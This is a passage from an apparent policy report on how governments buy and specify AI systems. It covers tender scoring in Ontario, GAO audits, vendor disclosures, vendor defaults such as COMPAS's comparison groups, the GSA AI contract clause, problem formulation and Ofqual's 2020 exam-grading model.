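A minimum score suits qualities that nothing else can replace, such as accuracy, since a vendor's local head office does not help a patient whose record shows the wrong drug. But one unlucky recording could put a good product below the minimum, and if officials set the minimum too high, they may have no vendors left to buy from. The approved scribes averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy, so a minimum of 14 might have excluded many of them.

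Two invented bidders show how the methods differ. Lakeside is a Toronto company with poor notes. Harbour is based outside the province and has very good ones.

| Criterion | Maximum | Minimum, if used | Lakeside | Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | none | 150 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 20 | 10 | 4 | 19 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Security | 93 | 47 | 50 | 85 |
| Other privacy and legal controls | 120 | none | 85 | 110 |
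| Contract, clinical format and business | 128 | none | 115 | 108 |
| Total | 530 | 371 | 406 | 361 |

Under the rules Ontario used, Lakeside gets on the list and Harbour misses it by ten points. With minimum scores added, Lakeside fails on accuracy and bias. Harbour clears every minimum, but its total is still 361, so the province approves neither.

Harbour succeeds only if the weights change. Suppose officials cut local presence to 53 points, or 10 per cent, and move the other 106 points to accuracy, raising it to 126. If each bidder earns the same share of the marks on each criterion as before, Lakeside's score falls to 327 and Harbour's rises to 442.

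Supply Ontario's partial acceptance would therefore exclude the worst scribes but do little to favour the best. With a minimum of 10, a perfect scribe would be only 10 points ahead of one that barely passed, and a rival could make up the difference with 6.3 per cent of the local-presence score. For a medical tool, the safer design is to test a few essential qualities, require a minimum score for each, and give them enough weight to affect who wins.

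### When the buyer cannot write the requirement

Ontario's evaluators knew what a good medical note looks like, but many buyers of AI find it hard to describe what they want. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal spending for Congress, examines 13 purchases in depth. Four were by the Department of Defense, four by Homeland Security, three by Veterans Affairs and two by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies. The auditors chose the purchases for variety, so the sample can show what goes wrong but not how often. They read 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025 and interviewed the officials involved.

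Some of these purchases were agency-directed, meaning that officials began with a need and looked for a product. For instance, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted AI to help draft plans for protecting communities from natural disasters. Others were vendor-driven, as when GSA bought software to track building maintenance and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that was not in the requirements.

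Agency-directed buying lets officials write their needs into the contract, but leaders at Veterans Affairs said an award can take two years. Vendor-driven buying is faster, but the contract may contain no terms about AI. The agency is then exposed to unexpected costs and to a model that becomes less reliable over time, and an auditor has no written goal to check the chatbot against.

Even when the need was clear, officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble defining requirements. The Department of Defense first funded Maven, which searches images for potential military targets, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials then could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables, and they are now adding performance measures before awarding the next contracts. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help assess benefit claims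 struggled to write criteria for comparing bidders because it had too few technical experts. FEMA's planning team met its deadline by using an existing contract, but the terms of that contract did not let it require the vendor to test the system after the award.

Testing was difficult everywhere. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet. Maven's managers instead gave several vendors small contracts and tried out their products before committing to a large one. Federal guidance from April 2025 also tells agencies to test before they buy. For independent evaluations, it recommends data that resemble real use and that the vendor cannot see. Ontario's test did not meet that standard because the vendors had the recordings.

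None of the four buying agencies systematically recorded what it learned. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs retired a tool for spotting suicide risk in survey answers after deciding it added too little for its cost. Its officials didn't document the lessons, although the department has several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. The four agencies have agreed to start collecting lessons, so future buyers may find out why an earlier requirement failed.

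### Asking the vendor

A buyer without experts can ask the vendor to explain its own product. The GovAI Coalition, which was set up by US state and local governments and includes more than 600 public bodies, publishes a form for this called the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open questions on topics such as intended use, training data and performance. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government. Two researchers used a published rubric to score how much the answers disclosed, from 1 to 3.

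Buyers could usually learn what a product was for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got full marks for describing the intended use and its limits. Twenty-two got the lowest mark for describing the training data, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods" or "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one included no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance.

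The numbers that vendors did give were hard to use. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a city cannot judge from that figure how the system would handle its own residents' questions. Another answered the performance question by reporting a 70 to 90 per cent cut in the time staff spend writing reports. That saving might interest a finance director, but it does not measure whether the reports are correct. No vendor had used a public set of test cases, so buyers could not compare products.

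The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition posts completed forms in a searchable registry. Vendors treated the forms partly as advertisements and feared that competitors would read any technical detail. Many had built their products on another company's model and did not know what had gone into it. Some officials didn't want the technical detail, and one cared only whether the product would solve the problem.

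Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works best as the start of a conversation, and they advise the coalition not to certify products based on the form alone. The vendors they studied had joined an initiative for openness, so companies outside it may well disclose less.

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) proposes making vendor fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing a contract. There is a good case for stronger terms, since in thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, 77 per cent of the provisions were standard boilerplate and only 2.4 per cent dealt with fairness and accountability. A compulsory fact sheet would stop vendors from leaving boxes empty, but they still could not report facts they don't have about an upstream model. A buyer would get more from asking for a specific result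 on a specific set of cases and then repeating the test.

Checklists for the buyer's own staff have a similar weakness. Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Procurement Checklists*, studied Canada's directive on automated decisions and guidelines from the World Economic Forum. They asked a Harvard research group to find ways to obey the Forum's text while defeating its purpose, and most of these involved reading a requirement narrowly. For example, a vendor could escape a demand for transparency by claiming that its model was too complex to explain, and a procurement officer might not know that a simpler model would work as well.

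Zick and colleagues compare such checklists to a pilot's, which helps an expert avoid forgetting something but does not enable a passenger to fly. Canada's directive requires tests for unintended bias in the data. A generalist could in good faith mark that requirement as met for a model that predicts reoffending equally accurately for Black and white defendants, even if its mistakes overstate the risk for Black defendants and understate it for white defendants.

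### Signs of trouble in a tender file

An auditor can start by finding the criterion that covers each requirement in the mandate, setting its score to zero and giving an imaginary bidder full marks on the rest. If the total still clears the pass mark, the requirement is optional unless somebody verified it at an earlier stage. Repeating the calculation for criteria that have little to do with the mandate shows whether any of them has become compulsory. If a requirement has no criterion, the file should show who chose to leave it out.

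The scoresheet may also differ from the public description of the tender. Supply Ontario gives clinics an overview of its key criteria for scribes, covering clinical features, privacy and security. The overview omits presence in Ontario, which carried more points than any other criterion.

It is also a bad sign if vendors earned points for delivering a document that nobody assessed, or met a mandatory condition just by declaring that they met it. The evaluators' written comments are worth reading closely, because a serious fault can appear there without affecting the result, as the wrong drugs did in Ontario.

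Finally, the file should record who approved the weights and why, in an entry dated before the bids arrived. If the only reason given is that an earlier tender used the same weights, nobody has decided how much accuracy should count in this one.

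## Buying a product whose behaviour is already set

A tender at least gives officials a chance to write down what they want. They may never get that chance when the government buys a finished product, or when a vendor adds AI to software the government already uses, as happened with the building-maintenance system in GAO's sample. The product comes with default settings, which the vendor has usually chosen for all its customers at once.

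Suppose the heating agency rents ordinary case-management software, and its staff have always dealt with the oldest application first. Then an update adds an AI feature that puts the applications staff can finish fastest at the top of the list. Families with missing papers or complicated households now wait longest, and some of them live in the coldest homes. A product team at the vendor, rather than any official, chose this order, perhaps because most of the vendor's customers count the cases they close each day.

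In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification existed before anyone wrote a requirement. A careful buyer can still write the requirement and check the product against it. If the buyer doesn't, an auditor will have no written requirement to compare with the software's behaviour.

### How AI enters a city without a tender

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Most worked in IT or innovation departments, and five of the seven cities had no capacity to build AI themselves. AI often reached these cities by a route that skipped some or all of the steps of a tender:

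- Purchasing cards. Employees may spend up to a fixed sum at their own discretion, and many AI subscriptions cost less than that. One city's pilot of generative AI cost $5.
- Free tools. Anyone can open ChatGPT or a transcription website, and there is no payment for a purchasing office to notice.
- Donations. Universities, foundations and companies give AI away. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".
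- Piggyback contracts. A city adopts a contract that another government has already signed with the vendor, often without renegotiating it.
- Additions to existing contracts. The vendor puts AI into a product the city already pays for.

A procurement director told the researchers that spending thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. Price is a poor guide to the risk of an AI tool, though it is a sensible one for furniture, where a cheap purchase can do only limited damage. In one city, an employee used a free transcription service that could have passed residents' information to the vendor, which might then have used it to improve its models.

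The route also determines who makes the decision. In the city where an IT director whom the study calls Adrian worked, departments such as the police could buy technology without consulting his office, and he often learned of small purchases afterwards. Another city centrally reviewed everything involving a vendor, including gifts. So in some places one employee with a card could accept a vendor's defaults on the city's behalf, even though the same product would have needed a specialist's approval elsewhere.

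Even a specialist's review could miss the defaults. IT departments usually checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with their other systems, and assumed it would work as programmed. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

### Why cities lack leverage

Some vendors were helpful. One that sold autonomous drones disclosed their limitations, and the city changed its usage policy to keep the drones out of places where they were less accurate. But Johnson and colleagues heard many more stories of vendors who refused basic requests. They would not report accuracy for different demographic groups, say whether city data would train their models, or let a city opt out of new AI features. They often said the information was their intellectual property.

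The cities were in a weaker negotiating position because they generally had to sign a contract before they could use a product and see how it behaved. Once the harm became apparent, several employees regretted terms they had accepted, but by then the contract could seldom be changed. One city that couldn't reach its vendor discovered that it was entitled to only five support calls.

Software that a city depends on is also harder to drop. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but six of the 19 interviewees described struggling to switch off AI features in products they could not do without.

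Cities also differed in how much authority they gave their own staff. Three had created a separate AI review, which could cover free and cheap tools that the purchasing office never saw. In one city that required such a review, an IT director rejected a product because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Elsewhere reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving reviewers explicit power to reject a system, which takes few resources and does not depend on the vendor's goodwill.

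The researchers conclude that cities most often acquire AI without a formal competition. That may well be right, but it is based on employees' accounts rather than a count of purchases. They found their interviewees through professional contacts, mostly in large cities, and did not interview vendors. Smaller cities have fewer specialists and probably even less leverage over vendors.

### Is a default a policy?

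Mulligan and Bamberger argue that governments should treat many of these settings as policy. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who designs a machine-learning system makes choices about goals, values and risk. For example, somebody must decide whether it is worse to flag a harmless person or to miss a dangerous one.
2. When a government uses the system, those choices are policy. They replace the judgement of policymakers or frontline staff, and they apply to every case.
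3. An agency that makes policy needs reasons informed by expertise, and a process that the public can see and take part in. US administrative law already demands this of many agency decisions, and courts can overturn those that are "arbitrary and capricious".
4. Purchasing supplies neither the reasons nor the process. Procurement law protects price, competition and fairness between bidders, and generally only a losing competitor can challenge the result.

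The main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Wisconsin judges consulted it in sentencing, although the state's supreme court forbids them to use gender as a sentencing factor. When a defendant named Eric Loomis objected to its use in his case, Wisconsin replied that COMPAS gave men and women the same assessment but then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender.

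The choice of comparison group can change who is labelled high risk, which could affect how long someone spends in prison. Suppose the program scores everyone out of 100 and labels the top tenth of the comparison group high risk. If men and women are compared separately, and the top tenth starts at 70 for men and 55 for women, a woman who scores 60 is high risk but a man with the same score is not. If everyone is in one group and the top tenth starts at 67, neither is high risk. Either choice can be defended, since separate groups compare people with their peers and a single group gives the same label for the same score.

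The courts never established how COMPAS used gender. In 2017 the federal government told the US Supreme Court that the use of gender raised "a serious constitutional question", but that Loomis's case was unsuitable for answering it because the program's treatment of gender was unclear. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Mulligan and Bamberger looked for evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about gender when it bought the program, found none, and infer that the state left the matter to the vendor. Officials may have discussed it without keeping a record, but without one they could not have given a court their reasons.

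Taken literally, the argument would stop government buying. Every product, even a paper form or a spreadsheet, embodies choices, and an agency can't hold a public consultation on each of them. Officials also approve the purchase, so they have arguably adopted the product's defaults. And a judge who reads a COMPAS score is still free to ignore it.

Mulligan and Bamberger answer the first point by reserving the full process for design choices that restrict an agency's future discretion or select between methods on the basis of values. That would include the comparison group in COMPAS but not the colour of a button. Having approved the purchase is a weak defence if the official didn't know the setting existed, and the judge's freedom doesn't help much if the judge can't find out what the score means.

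Somebody has to find the important settings before anyone can debate them. Mulligan and Bamberger would give this work to a central team of government technologists, modelled on two federal units, 18F and the US Digital Service. The government has since closed 18F and turned the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, so an agency today is more likely to depend on the vendor for a list of these settings.

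### A rule about a default

The federal government is a much larger customer than any city, and in 2025 it set out to control one kind of default directly. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed that July, requires agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) that comply with two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. A user who asks for a picture of the Founding Fathers would reasonably object to such changes, which the user's employer never chose.

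The principles then went to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. In December 2025, OMB issued guidance telling agencies to write the principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as an acceptable-use policy and a system card, a developer's description of a model and its test results. The requirement for how a model behaves thus became partly a requirement for vendor documentation.

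The requirements then passed to GSA, the federal buying agency, which drafted a standard clause for the contracts it manages. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, dates the first draft to January 2026. GSA published further drafts in March and June and released the final wording at the end of September.

The March wording below comes from GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) describes the June changes, and Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) quotes the final version.

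| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the duty | "Commercial efforts to ensure" | "Ensure" | "Reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" |
| Factual questions | The system "must be truthful" and put "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first | Same principle | The model should put "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first |
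| Uncertainty | The system must acknowledge it where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Same principle | Near-identical words |
| Neutrality | A "neutral, nonpartisan tool" that does not favour "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | Same principle | No such duty |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor has dealt with performance issues | Same | "At any time" |
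| Contractor's bill if the agency ends the contract for breach | Reasonable costs of removing the system | Capped | At most 25 per cent of the affected order |

GSA's March draft departed from the order in two ways. It applied the principles to AI systems of every kind, while the order covers only language models. It also left out the order's exception allowing developers to build in a partisan judgement if the user asked for it or can readily see it. Without that exception, a cautious contractor might have wondered whether its model was allowed to write a partisan speech for a press officer who asked for one, such as a defence of the President's budget.

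In June GSA limited the clause to language models. But it also made the central duty absolute by removing the words "commercial efforts". Nobody knows how to guarantee that a language model's output will always be true, so a contractor could have done everything possible and still been in breach. The final wording fixed this by making the duty about the contractor's conduct.

The repair introduced some ambiguity. The contractor must use reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy "and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second "must" may not be qualified by "reasonable efforts", and it is unclear whether the contractor or the model must acknowledge uncertainty.

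### What an agency can test

Factual accuracy is the easiest part to test. An agency can ask a model 500 questions with known answers and count the errors, then add questions that nobody can answer and check whether its output states that the answer is unknown. But the error count doesn't establish whether the contractor has complied, because a contractor whose model makes 40 errors may still have made reasonable efforts. To judge that, the agency would need to know what the contractor tried and what else it could have tried at a reasonable cost.

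GSA removed the neutrality duty from the final clause but still lets the government test models for neutrality. The government may assess a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and for "other factors determined by the Government". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must also supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although GSA cut the list of principles from the clause. A contractor who wants to know what the phrase means has to go back to the executive order.

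What counts as ideological will therefore depend heavily on whoever writes the government's test. The March draft let the government keep its benchmarks secret, with good reason, because a vendor that knows the questions can train a model to pass them. But an agency could still tell vendors the standard by publishing its definition with a few examples, and keep only the questions secret. It might ask for one speech in favour of a bill and one against it, and publish in advance how evaluators will compare their length, accuracy and tone.

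The contractor decides how to train the model and what to do when reputable sources disagree, and it initially decides which efforts are reasonable. It must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, but it also judges whether a change is material.

### Who wanted the clause changed

People who disagree with the President about diversity programmes can still support a federal rule, because a government that uses a model to draft reports and answer the public has a legitimate interest in whether the model favours a party or distorts facts. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she wants the government to evaluate models for bias. But she objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which could mean very different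 things to different people and might become a pretext for refusing to deal with a company.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another digital rights group, called the final terms a significant improvement. He thinks the shorter wording leaves less opportunity for political pressure, though an official could still use the language about objectivity to coerce a vendor. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most references to the principles with "Hallelujah". She thinks the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is, technically and contractually.

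Industry had lobbied for softer duties. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility for what a model does. Palantir wanted the rule withdrawn. Some critics shared the administration's aims. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment on the March draft, warned that the draft would undermine its own objectives and the President's wider AI policy. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, sees many improvements in the final version but says parts of it could still keep firms out of the government market.

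GSA says it listened to these comments to reduce duplicated work, clarify definitions and make the clause commercially workable. The record supports that in at least one place. At a public session in July, Tillipman proposed a test for deciding which information about the government's use of AI needs protection, and the final clause contains a definition close to hers. Mulligan and Bamberger could take this as evidence that public process improves a purchasing rule. But the public commented on the wording of a contract and had no say in the settings of any particular model.

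It is a close question whether the order's aim degraded on the way. The final clause is plainly weaker on neutrality, but officials weakened it openly, after two rounds of comment, which is very different from deleting a warning before the other department sees it. GSA can change its own clause but not the executive order, which still binds the agencies that buy through GSA, and no published explanation reconciles the two. Agencies that want to comply with the order may have to write their own neutrality terms, which may differ.

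### From the contract to the model

The company that signs the contract then has to make the model comply with the term, but often it did not build the model. It may be a reseller or a consultancy that rents access from a developer. According to Jenner & Block, an AI supplier might not know that it is serving a federal contract.

The final version of the GSA's AI contract clause makes this gap harder to close. It obliges the contractor to make efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause defines a subcontractor as a firm that handles government data. If a cloud company runs the model on its own servers, the developer may never handle that data. The duty to train would then fall on a reseller that does not train models, while the clause could leave out the developer. Nvidia had argued that "obligations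 should follow the data, not the model's authorship". That principle is sound for protecting data, but a model's behaviour depends mainly on its developer.

If a developer does accept the term, its staff can apply it in several ways. They can change the training, in which the model learns from examples and from ratings of its answers. They can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every user's question, or add filters that block certain requests or answers. Many developers keep written rules for how their models should behave, and a contract term may first become a line in those rules.

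A system prompt is much easier to change than a model's training, and a vendor can write a separate one for each customer, so it is the most likely place for a federal requirement to end up. GSA's March draft prohibited the system from refusing work because of a vendor's own discretionary policies, but added that the vendor need not retrain the model. A vendor could therefore comply by deleting an instruction to refuse from the system prompt, but the model might still refuse if it had learned to do so during training.

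In an invented but plausible case, a contract lawyer sends the developer's policy team a sentence requiring the model to acknowledge uncertainty. The team writes that the model should "note when evidence is mixed", and trainers ask raters to reward answers that do so. The raters are in a hurry and reward any answer that sounds cautious, so the model learns to hedge about settled facts as well. The evaluation team counts how often the model expresses uncertainty, sees the number rise and reports success. Each group followed the wording it received, but a caseworker who asks for the legal income limit now gets a paragraph about differing views.

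A buyer sees little of this directly. It can see the model's answers and, under GSA's clause, ask for documentation, although Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the June draft exempted trade secrets. It may get the system prompt if the vendor agrees, but it will rarely see the training data or the instructions to raters. The final clause has a category for "fully open" models, whose data, code and parameters anyone can inspect. A buyer's experts could examine much more of such a model, but the parameters alone (the numbers that training produced) don't reveal what the developer rewarded.

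The answers are therefore the buyer's best evidence, provided they come from the product its staff use. The March draft rightly gave the government access to test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", with the system prompt and filters in place. The buyer's own choices are part of that configuration. For example, an agency that adds an instruction to keep every answer under 50 words may remove caveats the contract asked for. Where compliance depends on such choices, the final clause requires the contractor to provide guidance and the technical means to make them correctly.

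### Looking for decisions that nobody made

If there is no contract, an auditor can identify AI tools from card statements, lists of installed software and vendors' release notes, and by asking staff which free ones they use. For each tool that affects the public, the auditor can list the settings that change who gets what, such as the order of a queue, the threshold for an alert or the group used for comparison.

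As in a trace table, each setting needs the name of the official who chose it and the date of the choice. If that date is later than the tool's first use, the public lived under the vendor's choice until then. If no official is named, someone responsible for the policy should now decide whether to keep the setting and write down why. Sometimes the vendor will refuse to disclose a setting, as the company refused to disclose basic performance information to the city that turned its product down. Such a refusal is a good reason not to buy a tool that helps decide a prison sentence or a family's income.

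## Choosing what the model predicts or optimises

Even a buyer with a clear written requirement has more to decide if the system will learn from data. A computer can't learn from a sentence like "send advisers to the coldest homes". A data scientist first has to restate it as the prediction of some quantity that a dataset contains, a step known as problem formulation. For the heating agency, it involves at least four decisions:

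- The target variable is the quantity that the model predicts, here unpaid energy bills, since nobody has measured the temperature in most homes.
- The training data are the past cases from which the model learns. The agency may have records only for families who once asked for help.
- The error measure determines how heavily each kind of mistake counts during training.
- The threshold turns a score into an action, such as a visit.

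Setting the threshold requires a judgement about harm, although it looks like a technical choice. Suppose that missing a cold home is nine times as bad as a wasted visit. If a home has a probability p of being cold, the expected harm is 9p from skipping it and 1 − p from visiting it, counting a wasted visit as 1. The agency should therefore visit whenever 9p is greater than 1 − p, which is when p is above 0.1. A data scientist who uses 0.5 instead is treating the two mistakes as equally bad. The minister would probably have a view on that, but may never learn that there was a choice to make.

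### How the data changed the question at a car-loan company

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied this work at a large US internet company, where one of them spent six months as a data scientist and conducted more than 50 interviews. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying.

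The business team first agreed that a good lead was one that brought the dealer business, and then that it was someone the dealer would finance. Dealers had different standards, so the task was to match each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists had too little data to predict those decisions.

The team then turned to credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, with boundaries that varied by supplier. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances, so the team reduced the task to predicting who was above 500. This also failed, because many people fell in the range from 476 to 525 and the models sorted them only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data didn't help, and the team couldn't tell whether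 commercial data would be worth the price without buying it. The company halted the project.

Each substitution was reasonable, but together they would have changed how people were treated. Under the matching plan, nearly everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. With a cut-off at 500, people below it might never reach one, including some whom a dealer would have financed. But matching would have reproduced any prejudices the dealers had. Passi and Barocas did not see the team debate either effect. By the end, a business analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of separating scores just above and below 500, which was not the problem his managers had set out to solve.

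CarCorp's managers were free to redefine a good lead because they set the goal. In a public agency, the same substitutions could change who receives a service, which a data team has no authority to decide. The study does not show how often government teams make such substitutions, but they face the same temptation to predict whatever their records contain.

### Exam grades without exams

On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the coronavirus pandemic. These included GCSEs, which pupils take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and which universities use to select students. Pupils would instead receive the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. Nobody could observe those grades, so the grading had to rely on a proxy.

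Five days later Williamson told Parliament that the spread of grades would resemble that of other years. According to the exam regulator's technical report, Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), his reason was to spare pupils "a systemic disadvantage". On 31 March, in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*, Williamson (2020) cited the risk to standards and formally directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". The promise that pupils would do no worse than their predecessors was becoming a limit on how much better they could do.

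Ofqual then consulted the public and had received 12,623 responses by the time it published its decisions on 22 May (Ofqual, 2020). It had proposed five aims, and 89 per cent of respondents agreed with them. The first was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved. The others were to treat subjects and pupils alike, to avoid systematic advantage or disadvantage, to choose a method that exam boards could deliver, and to make the method easy to explain. Ofqual did not mention the national spread of grades in any of the five aims.

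Support for the method was weaker. Fifty-four per cent agreed that past results should count for more than teachers' grades, and 45 per cent agreed that the model should ignore whether a school was improving. Ofqual ignored improvement because few schools improve steadily. Only 0.8 per cent of schools had GCSE results that rose by more than the national average in both 2015 and 2016.

Respondents could not calculate how these principles would affect a particular class. Ofqual explained in its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) that it would publish the precise details only on results day, because some schools might otherwise work out their grades early.

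### One class under the formula

Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil in each subject, and ranked the pupils from strongest to weakest. Ofqual tested several statistical models on results from 2019 and chose the Direct Centre Performance model, which predicts the grades of a whole class from the school's record in that subject. For each grade, the calculation is:

P = c + r(q − p)

- P is the predicted percentage of this year's class that will reach the grade or better.
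- c is the percentage of the school's past pupils who reached it, over three years for A levels.
- q is the percentage of this year's class that would reach it if they did as well as pupils across the country with similar GCSE results.
- p is the same estimate for the school's past pupils.
- r is the share of pupils whose earlier exam results are on record. If the share differs between this year's class and past ones, the lower figure applies.

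So the model starts from the school's history and adjusts it if this year's pupils arrived with better or worse results. In Ofqual's own example, a class of 35, the figures for grade B are c = 42.7, q = 43.7, p = 38.3 and r = 0.89:

P = 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5

Since 47.5 per cent of 35 is 16.6, 17 pupils get a B or better. The teachers' ranking determines which 17.

| Grade | Predicted share at this grade or better | Pupils who get it, by rank |
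|---|---|---|
| A* | 7.9% | 1 to 3 |
| A | 22.7% | 4 to 8 |
| B | 47.5% | 9 to 17 |
| C | 79.1% | 18 to 28 |
| D | 92.3% | 29 to 32 |
| E | 96.9% | 33 and 34 |
| Ungraded | 100% | 35 |

The formula does not use the grades that teachers submitted. Even if teachers had expected every pupil to get at least a C, the pupil ranked last would fail at this stage, because four of the school's previous 89 pupils had failed. Similarly, if nobody at a school had achieved an A in three years, and its new pupils had GCSE results similar to those of earlier pupils, the formula would not give its best pupil an A. Like Robodebt's averaging, the method treated a pattern in a group as a fact about a person.

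Finally, exam boards moved the grade boundaries in each subject so that national results matched a prediction as closely as possible.

### The exemption for small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual gave teachers' grades more weight in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of pupils this year and the number in the historical data:

H = 1 ÷ (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

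If H was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, the model set the spread of grades. Between 5 and 15, the result was a weighted mix of the two. For example, a class of 8 at a school with 24 past pupils has an H of 12, so teachers' grades get a weight of (15 − 12) ÷ (15 − 5), or 30 per cent, and the model gets 70 per cent.

Ofqual knew that teachers' grades would probably be generous and that small classes would benefit. It considered lowering results in larger classes to compensate, but decided that this would be unfair to those pupils. In Latin and music, where most classes were small, the share of A and A* grades exceeded the national prediction by 19.7 and 17.5 percentage points respectively, compared with 0.4 in mathematics.

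Compared with 2019, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual notes that such changes vary between types of school in any year. The exemption is still likely to be part of the explanation, because independent schools tend to teach in smaller groups than colleges do. It was a sensible statistical precaution, but it probably favoured independent schools, which nobody had intended.

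### How the national limit won

When A-level results came out on 13 August, 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 grades, about 281,000, were lower than the teachers' grades. Some 25,000 were lower by two grades or more, and only 2.2 per cent of all grades were higher.

Ofqual had anticipated the conflict. It acknowledged in its report that marking a significant proportion of pupils too low would do far more damage than marking some too high, and that this might justify more generous results. It weighed this against the credibility of the grades, the interests of pupils in other years who would compete for the same places, and universities' need for stable results. It also had a legal duty to maintain standards and a direction from the minister. It chose to keep results broadly in line with earlier years and to be lenient where it could within that limit.

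Ofqual had a target for the national share of pupils at each grade in every subject, and the model's last step moved grade boundaries until results came close to those targets. Ofqual had no such target for fairness to individual pupils, because nobody knew what any pupil would have scored. It could use accuracy only to choose between models, by testing them on an earlier year. No step in the chosen model's calculation could detect that a particular pupil had been misjudged.

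By this report's definition, most of this was not degradation, because Williamson asked for a stable spread of grades and Ofqual consulted on giving more weight to statistics. But he seems to have believed that he could fully achieve both goals. In a second *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), dated results day, he described his "over-riding priority" as grades that reflected the work pupils had put in. If that was the priority, the model was wrong to put a stable spread first.

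### Ofqual's defence and the reversal

Ofqual's case for adjusting teachers' grades is strong. Those grades would have raised the share of A* from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year, and the share of B or better from 51.1 to 64.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Some schools were more generous than others, and there had been no time to train teachers to a common standard. Without an adjustment, pupils at a cautious school would have lost university places to equally able pupils at an optimistic one.

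Research suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their exact grades, so the model used teachers' rankings. Ofqual decided against predicting each pupil's grade from that pupil's own earlier results, which it thought could amount to profiling. It found no evidence that its model had introduced bias against any social or ethnic group. Overall, 96.4 per cent of grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Pupils who were unhappy with their grades could sit an exam in the autumn.

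The evidence that the model was accurate is weaker than it sounds. In tests on 2019 data, which excluded classes of fewer than ten, the model came within one grade of the actual result for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a one-grade error can lose a pupil a university place, and the tests assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly. The bias analysis covered groups, not individuals, so it could not show whether the model was unfair to a gifted pupil at a school with poor past results. Ofqual could have asked schools for evidence on the 25,000 largest grade reductions before issuing them, although this would have been a lot of work in a short summer.

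On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the model's reductions. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each pupil received the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. At least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were therefore A or A*, compared with 25.2 per cent the year before. Pupils were no longer marked down because of their school's history, but the limit on grade inflation was lost and the differences between cautious and generous schools returned.

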